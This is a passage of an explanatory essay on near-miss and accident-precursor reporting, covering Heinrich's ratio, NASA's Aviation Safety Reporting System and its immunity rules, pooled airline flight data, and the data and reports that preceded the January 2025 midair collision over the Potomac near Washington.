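# Near-miss and accident-precursor programs as substitutes for learning from disasters

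## What near misses and precursors are

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or chance stopped it. For example, two airliners might pass a few hundred feet apart, or a crane might drop its load where nobody is standing. The term "accident precursor" is broader and covers any event or lasting condition that forms part of a possible accident sequence. A corroded safety valve is a precursor even when nothing goes wrong. Airlines, nuclear regulators, chemical companies and hospitals all run programs that record and study near misses and precursors, and several recent proposals would extend the practice to artificial intelligence.

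Near-miss and precursor programs exist because people learn badly from accidents that are both rare and terrible. Airlines and reactor operators cannot rely on trial and error, as Tamuz (2004) explains in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, because accidents are too few to provide much data and each one does too much harm to be accepted as a way of learning. Even a long investigation of a single crash may not establish which of the earlier conditions were causes and which were coincidences, and disputes over liability make this harder. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) adds that the wreckage may be too badly damaged to reconstruct what happened, and that witnesses may be out of reach or unwilling to talk. After a near miss, the equipment is usually intact and the people involved can describe what they saw.

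An event can stand in for an accident only if it happens often enough to be counted, does little harm, and comes about in the same way the accident would. The third condition is the hardest to meet, since every workplace produces hundreds of small mistakes that meet the first two.

### The accident sequence

Safety engineers describe an accident as a sequence of events. The idea is about a century old. According to a history poster from TU Delft in the Netherlands, the early safety writer DeBlois viewed accidents as chains of events that start with a hazard.

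In an invented fuel depot, the hazard is gasoline. The initiating event, the disturbance that starts the sequence, is a delivery that keeps flowing after the tank has reached its intended level. Three barriers, which are technical or human safeguards that can stop the sequence, stand between that event and a fire. An operator watches the level on a screen. If he misses the rise, an alarm sounds at a higher level, and if nobody acts on the alarm, an automatic valve shuts the pipe. If all three fail, gasoline spills over the rim and, to keep the example simple, always catches fire.

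*Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) defines a precursor as any such sequence that is cut short, and a near miss as one cut short close to the end. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines a near miss more strictly, as a progression of events that one further event would have turned into an accident. By that definition, the only near miss at the depot would be an overrun that the valve stopped. Many programs accept much milder events, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves "precursor" for events whose calculated probability of leading to reactor core damage is above a threshold.

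Precursor conditions, minor accidents and mere errors are easy to confuse with near misses. In a precursor condition, nothing has happened yet, but part of an accident sequence is already in place, as when the float that measures the tank's level has been sticking for months. Gnoni and Saleh call this an accident pathogen, and they blame much of the confusion among workers about what to report on definitions that cover only events. A minor accident has done a little harm. It may be a small version of a large accident, like a tank fire that the crew puts out in a minute, or it may be unrelated to one, like a driver's wrist sprained on a hose. A mere error is not part of any accident sequence. A driver who writes the wrong date on a delivery note has made a mere error, but one who enters the wrong volume may have started an overrun.

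Whether a mistake counts as a near miss or precursor depends on what it could have led to, and judging that requires a model of how the accident would unfold. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a precise definition of reportable precursors may be impossible for new or immature technologies.

### How many warnings come before one accident

Suppose deliveries overrun 100 times a year and each barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Of the 1,000 overruns in ten years, the operator misses about 100. The alarm fails in about 10 of those 100, and the valve fails in about one of those 10. Over ten years, the depot therefore has about one fire and nine near misses in which only the valve prevented a fire.

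A manager who waits for fires learns very little about the danger at this depot. The chance of ten years without a fire is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. At a depot twice as dangerous, it would still be about 14%, so a decade without a fire hardly helps the manager tell which kind of depot this is. The chance of ten years without a near miss at the valve is roughly one in ten thousand, so a manager who counts near misses will notice the problem early, probably in the first year or two.

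All of this assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the operator's screen, the alarm and the valve all take their readings from the same float, all three fail when the float sticks. The table gives the expected outcomes of 1,000 overruns. In every row, each barrier still fails one time in ten when tested alone.

| How the barriers fail | Alarm stops the overrun | Valve stops the overrun | Fires |
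|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| One tenth of each barrier's failures come from the shared float | 82 | 7 | 11 |
| All failures come from the shared float | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the middle row, the float sticks in only 10 of 1,000 overruns, and each of those 10 leads directly to a fire. Fires rise elevenfold while near misses at the valve fall slightly, so the number of near misses per fire drops from nine to less than one.

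The effect is just as bad for a depot whose barriers are otherwise better. If this depot also averages one fire in ten years, but nine in ten of its fires come from the shared float, it will see about two near misses at the valve in a decade instead of nine. A manager who judged by near misses would rate it safer than the first depot.

Precursor data can sometimes expose this kind of dependence. The National Academy of Engineering committee pointed out that if two failures tend to occur together, precursors involving both will turn up more often than predicted by a risk model that treats them as independent. This holds as long as at least one later barrier is unaffected by the shared fault. If the float served only the screen and the alarm, near misses at the valve would rise from nine to about sixteen, compared with roughly two fires, and an analyst would have a good chance of spotting the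 pattern. But if the shared fault also affects the last barrier, most of the events that would reveal it are fires.

Near misses are also ambiguous. The nine overruns that the valve stopped show that the valve works, but they show equally that the operator and the alarm failed nine times. People tend to settle on the more comforting interpretation. The same committee recounted that debris strikes from the insulating foam on the space shuttle's external tank were visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had suitable images. As the shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to regard the strikes as inevitable and an acceptable risk. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced the left wing of *Columbia*, and the orbiter broke up during re-entry.

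### Heinrich's ratio and the dispute over common causes

The best-known claim about the number of warnings comes from Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers insurance company in the United States. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety trainers have drawn this as a triangle ever since. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* notes that some later versions add a still larger layer of near misses beneath Heinrich's 300 no-injury accidents.

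Heinrich explained the reasoning behind the triangle more clearly in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper for insurance statisticians that separated the cause, the accident and the injury. For example, a worker's unsafe act causes him to collide with a fixed object, and the collision breaks his arm. Heinrich thought the severity of the injury was of little use for prevention. If it is a matter of chance whether the same collision causes a fracture, a bruise or no injury, then investigators can learn the same lesson from the harmless collisions as from the harmful one, and there are far more harmless ones.

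Later users stretched this into a general rule that small and large accidents share causes, so that cutting the small ones cuts the large ones in proportion. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls that rule a myth. He also looked for the research behind the numbers and could not find it. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Nobody can now check how Heinrich gathered or sorted his cases, so the figure of 300 deserves no weight as a measurement.

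The shared-cause claim could still be true without the exact ratio, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) cite a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes behind accidents of different severity, and one by Wright and van der Schaaf that found consistent causes. Yorio and Moore then used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test a related question, whether lesser events at a workplace predict a death there in the following year.

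The evidence for the triangle weakened when Yorio and Moore put all the types of event into one model and controlled for hours worked, since bigger mines have more events of every kind, including deaths. With these adjustments, each additional permanently disabling injury in one year multiplied the odds of a fatal accident in the next by 1.37, compared with 6.6 without them. Each reportable event without injury still had a small effect, multiplying the odds by 1.02 instead of 1.08. Each lost-time injury had multiplied the odds by 1.10 before the adjustments, but its effect was no longer distinguishable from chance.

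That last result is easier to understand given what American mines must report when nobody is hurt: unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than half an hour, ignitions of gas or dust, and failures of hoisting equipment. Each is a recognizable part of a mining disaster. In the year before a death, mines had 1.21 such events per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18 in other mine-years, nearly a sevenfold difference. The rate of lost-time injuries was only about twice as high. Some of the gap may reflect mine type, since the model controlled for hours but not for type. Nearly three quarters of the sample were stone, sand or gravel operations, most of which have no roof that could fall. The study also tested only whether the counts were correlated, not whether the causes were the same.

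Still, the pattern fits the narrow reading of Heinrich much better than the broad one. Within one kind of accident, where the same energy escapes and who is nearby is a matter of luck, a harmless case is good evidence about a harmful one. But a sprained wrist and a tank fire arise from different sequences of events, so a depot could eliminate sprains without making a fire less likely.

According to Yorio and Moore, Manuele also argues that fatal accidents often happen with no warning from lesser events. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) says that in some sense every serious event has probably had a precursor, and that people have certainly dismissed or failed to recognize many of them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a precursor. Few accidents lack one if a stuck float counts, though a great many do if only injuries count.

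### The choices every program makes

Somebody has to notice these events and pass them on, and the rules for doing so shape what a program can learn.

A regulator can make reporting mandatory, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactor operators. Mandatory reporting captures the events the rule defines fairly completely, but far fewer of those outside it. Tamuz describes a near miss between aircraft over New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers never reported because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. Voluntary programs can invite people to report anything that worried them, so they may pick up dangers that rule-writers did not foresee. However, their totals are a poor measure of safety because the number of reports also depends on the incentives to report. A rise may come from worse safety or from greater trust in the program.

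Fear of punishment keeps many people from filing reports. Anonymous reporting protects senders from punishment, but it also prevents analysts from asking them follow-up questions. With a confidential report, the receiver can learn who sent it but does not pass the identity on. An analyst can then call to ask what the weather was like or which switch the pilot reached for. The sender has to trust the receiver, and some programs strengthen that trust with limited immunity, a promise not to penalize someone who reported in time, with stated exceptions such as crimes.

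Trust depends heavily on who receives the report. A regulator wants people to report their own mistakes but also penalizes mistakes, and Tamuz illustrates this conflict with two American channels for reporting the same event. A pilot who reported a near collision to the Federal Aviation Administration's own system could face enforcement action based on that report, but might qualify for immunity by sending the same account to NASA's confidential system. However, a third party like NASA can only recommend changes, and the regulator may not act on them.

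A program can also collect data automatically. Since 1986 computers in American air traffic control centers have detected when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Their counts are far more reliable than counts from voluntary reports, because people may forget to report an event or fear for their jobs if they do. But the computers record much less about why an event happened, and they detect only what somebody thought to program in advance. A narrative from a pilot or an operator is useless for measuring a rate, but it may describe a hazard that nobody had anticipated. Tamuz concludes that every design misses something and that an industry needs several systems running at the same time.

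## NASA's confidential reports from pilots and controllers

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Washington diverted to Dulles Airport because of bad weather and flew into Mount Weather, in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely.

Both crews misunderstood the phrase "cleared for the approach". A controller at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, gave TWA flight 514 this clearance at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport, without specifying a minimum altitude. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (put online by the FAA, 2022), the controller assumed that the crew were navigating for themselves and would keep clear of the ground. The crew assumed that a controller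 with radar would not clear them until it was safe to descend.

Their chart made matters worse. Its side view covered only the last six miles and showed an altitude of 1,800 feet, while its map view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch before a point called Round Hill. The captain noticed the higher figure but decided it did not apply to him. The aircraft struck the mountain about 25 miles from the airport, slightly below 1,800 feet.

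In October the United captain had also looked at the side view, seen 1,800 feet and descended straight to that altitude. According to *Early Warning*, an account of how confidential reporting developed, better weather allowed his crew to see the mountain and correct their mistake. They then told their company, which had set up a program that January for pilots to report hazards anonymously and without risking punishment.

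United investigated and contacted the Dulles tower. Afterward, United's representative believed that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when they had time. Several other United pilots read the chart correctly when the company asked them to. United therefore saw no need to make recommendations to the FAA and warned only its own crews. The FAA accepts in *Boeing 727-231*, its later review of the crash, that the accident might not have happened if the warning had been shared more widely.

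The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe procedures around airports. Witnesses told the Safety Board that people kept quiet because they feared punishment. However, some warnings had reached the FAA by other routes. The US Air Force had questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967, and TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that the confusion over clearances could be disastrous. The FAA issued a cautionary notice to controllers that December but cancelled it six months later. The Board concluded that the agency had not responded to long-standing concerns. A reporting system could have passed United's lesson on to TWA's pilots within six weeks, but the FAA could still have failed to act on the warnings it already had.

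### Why the FAA handed its program to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting program in the spring of 1975, and it largely failed. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a legal history of the program's early years, attributes the failure mainly to distrust. Between 1968 and 1971, the FAA had collected reports of midair near collisions under a promise of immunity. After about a year it withdrew the promise, reporting collapsed, and the agency ended the project. Many participants also believed that the FAA had omitted or manipulated data. When the FAA asked for reports again, most aviation organizations opposed the plan.

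NASA had no power to fine pilots or suspend their licenses, and researchers at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in aviation. The FAA agreed to let NASA receive and analyze the reports as an "honest broker". Associations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners negotiated changes, such as keeping airlines' names out of the database, and then recommended the program to their members. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

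Supporters later told Congress that reporting rose roughly tenfold. The system's designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. The offer to waive penalties cannot alone explain the increase, because the FAA's program had already made that offer in 1975. NASA's independence probably mattered a good deal, but the associations' endorsement came at the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects.

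### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer lands at Los Angeles in heavy rain and starts to turn onto a closed strip of pavement because she cannot make out the painted X that marks it as closed. The captain stops the aircraft in time. That evening she fills in NASA's form online, which she could also do by mail. She enters her name, address and telephone numbers in the top part, called the identification strip. Below it she enters her flying experience, the aircraft type and the weather, and then describes what happened in her own words.

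NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (figures to December 2023). The senior analysts are pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics, each with more than 30 years' experience, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a presentation by the system's director (Hooey, 2021). They first decide how urgent the report is and how much work to put into it. If the captain has also written in, they combine the two accounts into one record.

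The analysts briefly classify every report, but they fully analyze only some and add those to the public database. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) lists five kinds of event that are always included: near collisions in the air, controlled flight toward terrain, critical equipment problems, critical conflicts on the ground, and loss of control. The analysts use their judgment to choose among reports of other events.

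An analyst who needs more detail can telephone the first officer and ask, for instance, which lights were on and what the tower controller had told her. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of the people they tried.

NASA then mails the identification strip back to the person who filed the report, as proof of filing, and keeps no record of the name. The analyst also deletes identifying details from the story by hand and makes the date and time less precise. NASA later destroys the original. The report is confidential while the analysts may still have questions and anonymous afterwards, so nobody can ask that person more questions if a pattern emerges a year later.

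Analysts code the event under fixed headings, such as the type of aircraft and what went wrong, and a colleague checks the coding. The record then goes into a database that anyone can search online. NASA also prints excerpts in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter that had more than 33,200 email subscribers in 2023. Pilots at one airline can now read about mistakes made at another, which TWA's pilots could not do in 1974.

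If a report points to a hazard that somebody could remove, the analysts can alert whoever is responsible without waiting for the report to be coded. They send either an urgent bulletin or a less urgent notice "for your information". One notice in 2023 concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to paint a larger X closer to the runway edge, although NASA had no authority to require any of this.

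### What the immunity covers

One of the first officer's two protections is a federal regulation that forbids the FAA to use her report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless an accident or a crime is involved. NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential, and warns that it forwards them to the responsible agencies with the sender's identity attached.

The other protection matters when the FAA hears of the event from somebody else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft turn. The terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the system. The agency may still make a finding that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

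- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competency.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law in any earlier enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- She proves that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when she became aware of it or should have.

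The returned strip is her proof for the last condition. A finding against her counts even when the FAA waives the penalty, so she would normally have to wait five years before using the waiver again. Air traffic controllers have a separate reporting program with its own terms.

The original immunity, under the 1976 rules, was much broader. One person's timely report protected everyone involved in the event, and people could use the immunity any number of times. The FAA dropped its investigation once it learned that NASA held a report. In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the immunity and keep only the confidentiality.

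Bond argued that the waiver was shielding violators. In 1976 and 1977, his agency, the FAA, completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not take another 116 because of the immunity. He complained that at least one airline handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought the FAA would lose little if the reports stopped, since its regional directors believed they already knew of most of the problems.

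John Burton, the congressman who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, examined the cases Bond had complained about. In about 28% of them, the FAA had missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. Another 40% involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. The program's managers added that of about 3,300 FAA inquiries they had studied from 1978, only 175 matched a report in NASA's files.

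Burton's figures weaken Bond's case but don't refute it, because about a third of the blocked actions still support it. Bond was also right that a pilot who had reported nothing had done little to earn a waiver. But the broad rule existed so that a controller could describe a pilot's mistake, or a first officer a captain's, without exposing a colleague to punishment.

After a congressional hearing, the FAA and the program's advisory committee reached a compromise. The waiver remained, but it covered only the person who filed the report, who now had to prove having filed it. The FAA could also complete its investigation and make a finding. At first, any violation since 1975 disqualified a person, which was stricter than today's five-year limit.

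Reporting continued to grow, from about 400 reports a month in the system's early days to 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Narrowing the immunity clearly did not reduce reporting as withdrawing it had in the earlier near-collision program. Some of the growth may come from the change, as Eisenbraun predicted, because each crew member now needs a separate report to be protected. It is harder to tell whether people became less frank about their colleagues, because there is no record of the reports they chose not to write.

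Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) is evidence that people will report without a waiver of penalties. It began in 1982, and an independent charitable trust now runs it. CHIRP promises to protect the sender's identity but cannot offer immunity. It handles far fewer reports than NASA does, but Britain also has far fewer pilots, so the comparison does not show how many American reports depend on immunity.

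### What comes of the alerts

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, and had sent 7,436 alerts. The number of alerts has grown more slowly than the number of reports. The table combines NASA's totals with early figures from Billings, Lauber and colleagues' *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (1976) and yearly alert counts from Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2016).

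| Period | Reports received | Alerts sent | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | 130 | 11 |
| 2007 | 45,603 | 342 | 133 |
| 2014 | 90,100 | 159 | 567 |

Between 2007 and 2014 the number of reports almost doubled while the number of alerts fell by more than half. The easiest hazards may already have been fixed, or more of the reports may be duplicates or come from people who mainly want the waiver. Airlines' own reporting programs also forward their pilots' reports to NASA, and the airline may already have dealt with the problem. The totals aren't enough to determine which explanation matters most, but they show that the volume of reports doesn't measure how much the system discovers.

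The response to the alerts is a better measure, though an incomplete one. From 2007 to 2016 NASA sent 2,100 alerts and received 887 responses. Connell's 2017 presentation gives a response rate of 47.6%, but 887 is only 42% of 2,100, and the share of alerts answered may be lower still because several recipients can reply to the same one. This is what the 887 responses contained:

| Response | Share of responses |
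|---|---|
| Acted because of the alert | 21% |
| Started to act because of the alert, but had not finished | 12% |
| Had already started to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
| Agreed with the facts but saw no problem | 7% |
| Was still investigating | 4% |
| Other | 7% |

The first two rows total about 290 responses, or one for every seven alerts. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without writing back, so the true figure could well be higher. In the first quarter of 1976, by contrast, NASA had responses to 108 of its 130 alerts, and recipients were taking action on 70 of them.

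A notable share of recipients disputed the facts. NASA does not investigate reported events, and once it has removed the sender's identity, the recipient cannot ask that person for details. A report may also be wrong about the cause. In 2023, after an alert about ramp procedures at Charlotte, North Carolina, the airport concluded that the procedures were sound and that a ramp controller had given the crew an incorrect instruction.

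The program's largest claimed success is the "sterile cockpit" rule, which the FAA adopted in 1981. The rule forbids airline crews to chat or do unrelated tasks while taxiing, taking off, landing or flying below 10,000 feet, except in cruise. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told the NBAA (2012), an association of business aircraft operators, that the rule came from reports sent to NASA.

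But the hazard was known before NASA received its first report. In September 1974 an Eastern Air Lines crew who had been talking about politics and used cars flew into the ground short of the runway at Charlotte, and the Safety Board blamed poor cockpit discipline. NASA's reports could still have shown that crews who did not crash were often distracted in the same way, which would have made it harder to dismiss the accident as one crew's lapse. The reports probably helped the case for the rule, but the recollection of the program's own director 31 years later is not enough evidence that the rule originated with them.

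A much smaller success is easier to trace. One moonless night in the 1970s, a controller at Las Vegas told the pilot of an aircraft flying under visual rules that he could descend to 3,500 feet, and then gave him a heading. Worried about the terrain, the pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he was told that staying clear of the ground had been his own responsibility. His was the second such report from Las Vegas, as Eisenbraun recounts, and both pilots survived. NASA alerted the FAA that its controllers were sending aircraft toward high ground, and the FAA changed its procedures there.

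### Finding hazards and counting them

The system's main weakness, shared by all voluntary programs, is that its totals depend on people's willingness to report as well as on how often things go wrong. Suppose pilots take a wrong turn on the ground 1,000 times a year and report 5% of cases, while they stray from their assigned altitude 100 times and report 90%. NASA would receive 50 reports of wrong turns and 90 of altitude errors, so the rarer error would look almost twice as common. The immunity could easily produce such a gap in reporting rates, because a pilot who knows that radar has recorded a violation has a strong reason to file within ten days, while one whose mistake nobody saw has much less to gain.

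For the same reason, changes in the number of reports over time don't show that flying became safer or more dangerous. Reports doubled from 45,603 in 2007 to 91,970 in 2016, and fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

The sender's account may also be inaccurate. In its guidance on using the database, the FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. The agency advises that the reports should generally not be used to establish trends or how events are distributed. Many people do so anyway, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary.

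The program's defenders reply that its purpose was never to count events. Charles Billings, the NASA physician who led the system in its early years, thought its value lay in careful study of the stories, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events" (quoted by Hooey). Connell likewise describes the system as a way to detect weak signals and generate hypotheses that can then be tested against other data.

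This is a good defense of the system as it now operates, but its founders had hoped for more. In *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, which he wrote with Cheaney, Billings names epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, as one basis of the original design. The advisory committee also considered detecting trends one of the system's greatest potential strengths. In 1979 it worried that a change in who reported would distort the data just as trends were becoming visible.

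The weakness matters less when a single report is enough to establish that a hazard exists. In 2023 NASA issued an alert that two FAA charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. One report was enough, regardless of how many other pilots had noticed the error and not reported it. A large share of the alerts concern problems of this sort. From 2014 to 2023, the most common subject was the condition and maintenance of airport facilities, with 389 alerts, followed by aircraft systems with 295.

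Everyone already knows that some pilots fly tired, but an airline deciding whether to change its schedules needs to know how often it happens, on which routes, and whether the last change helped. Even a thousand reports from exhausted crews cannot answer those questions, because the airline does not know how many other crews were just as tired and did not report it. To measure how often something happens, airlines and the FAA need data that do not depend on anyone's decision to report, such as the recordings that aircraft make on every flight.

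## Pooled flight data and the 2025 collision over Washington

Airliners record their altitude, speed and control settings throughout every flight. Investigators have long read these recordings after crashes. Under a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) program, an airline's analysts also read them after ordinary flights and can count how many runway approaches were too fast or too steep. Airlines also collect reports from their pilots to find out why those approaches happened.

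Those reports go to the airline's aviation safety action program (ASAP). A committee from the airline's management, the pilots' union and the FAA reads each report and can arrange a fix. Once the committee accepts a report, nobody may use it to discipline the sender. The committee rejects reports that arrive late or involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the January 2025 collision that killed 67 people. The FAA runs a similar program for its air traffic controllers.

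A single airline has data only on its own flights and pilots. In 2007 the FAA and the industry began pooling their data in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). By 2024 more than 250 organizations were taking part, including 45 airlines. The pool contained flight recordings from more than 32 million flights, radar data from more than 120 million, and hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers.

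### Who may see the pooled data

Airlines treat their recordings and reports as their own property and contribute them voluntarily. The MITRE Corporation, a research organization that works for the FAA, holds the airlines' data without identifying details, according to ASIAS's *Overview*. A participating airline can compare its record with the combined record of the others. The program's rules allow its information to be used only for safety, not for punishment, according to FAA statements in *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*.

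These limits apply to safety officials too. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own safety inspectors had limited access to the confidential data, the news site HSToday reported. The NTSB may ask only about specific accidents involving American airlines. The ASIAS executive board must approve every request and review the data before the NTSB may publish it. The NTSB therefore could not have searched the airlines' pooled data for signs of danger at Washington before the 2025 collision.

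As at NASA, the secrecy keeps people willing to contribute, but it means few outsiders can check whether the analysts are asking the right questions.

### The collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, operated by the regional carrier PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport, beside the Potomac River. A controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which meant crossing the river from its east bank. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the same bank on a published path called Route 4. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 64 people on the airplane and the three on the helicopter. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

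Route 4 had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airplane descending normally to runway 33, and closer if it strayed toward the middle of the river. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, but the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed generally believed that staying below the limit would keep them clear of landing airplanes.

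Several barriers failed that night:

- The helicopter was at about 278 feet. Its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within the permitted error, so the crew thought they were below the limit.
- The helicopter's instructor told the controller that he could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. He was probably looking at the lights of a different airplane.
- The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but somebody on board pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words.
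- The airliner's collision-avoidance system announced "traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It could not go on to order an evasive maneuver because it suppresses such orders below 900 feet during a descent.

### What the records contained

The table shows the encounters that analysts found near the airport when they searched the FAA's radar data. The first three rows cover commercial airplanes and helicopters, and the second and third are subsets of the first. The last two rows come from a separate analysis of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4.

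| Distance between airplane and helicopter | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Less than 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 210 |
| Less than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| 1,000 feet or less | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
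| 500 feet or less | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight, and radar does not show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying, because two aircraft 1,500 feet apart and closing at 120 knots would meet in about seven seconds. They happened about twice a month, or once in every 11,000 airline takeoffs and landings. Some happened away from the approach to runway 33, which handled only about 7% of the airport's northbound landings.

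Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Some reports in the next table may describe the same event.

| Source of the reports | Period | Close calls reported |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, through ASAP | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers, voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers, mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
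| NASA's confidential system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The reports contained details that the radar counts lacked. Investigators read 13 of the reports sent to NASA between 2010 and 2024. Several described helicopters above their altitude limit, conflicts on the approach to runway 33, or one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes at once. All three conditions were present on the night of the crash. In April 2024 an airline pilot landing from the north reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned. The pilot asked for better separation between landing airplanes and helicopters along the river.

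These reports were a tiny share of the total. The 90 mandatory reports, for example, were among 172,518 that controllers filed about the area, so someone had to search the reports for helicopters to find them.

### The controllers who asked for a different route

In May 2013, a regional jet and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. Controllers in the airport's tower formed a helicopter working group in response. Former members told investigators that the group formally proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33, so that helicopters would fly above Interstate 295 instead of the river.

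The proposal went to the tower's manager. One member knew of no action or formal reply, while another recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". Members said they raised the idea again in later years. The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or a reply, so this account rests on the members' recollections.

In 2022 the group made a more modest proposal, to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart where pilots should watch especially carefully for other aircraft. It had chosen them using reports from the FAA's automated risk tool, and one was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023. It accepted other changes the group had proposed in response to noise complaints but refused the hotspots, saying that the term applied to movements on the ground and that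 the chart's specification did not include them.

The FAA could also have reconsidered the route without a proposal from the controllers. Its rules required an annual review of each helicopter chart, but it could not show investigators a record of one for Washington. The layout of the routes had not changed significantly since the FAA published the first chart in 1986.

### Collecting, analyzing, deciding and acting

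A precursor program can fail because nobody collects the data, nobody analyzes them, nobody with authority decides what to do, or nobody carries out the decision. The evidence from Washington is strongest for failures of analysis and decision.

The Army used its Black Hawks' flight data only for maintenance, although Defense Department policy required a safety program like the airlines' Flight Operational Quality Assurance programs. An Army official testified that the requirement had never been funded. The brigade's pilots had not filed a single hazard report in the year before the crash, even though the NTSB found that they generally felt free to raise concerns. Many may not have known that anything was wrong, because a helicopter can set off an airliner's collision warning without its own crew learning of it, and the FAA had no process for telling the crew. When one helicopter operator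 learned that its aircraft had triggered such warnings, it changed its procedures.

The FAA could have detected the danger despite the gap in the Army's data, because its radar also tracked the Army's helicopters. An analysis of that radar data from the 13 months before the crash covered 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4, which includes the collision site. About half of them, 260, exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The FAA had not previously used the data to look for such flights.

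The failure of analysis is the best documented. ASIAS supplied the counts of 15,214 and 85 within weeks of the crash, so the data had been available beforehand. The FAA had no standard definition of when two aircraft were too close. Its risk tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether people had followed the rules. They classified none as a near midair collision, which the FAA defines as an event in which aircraft risked colliding because they came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a crew reported a collision hazard.

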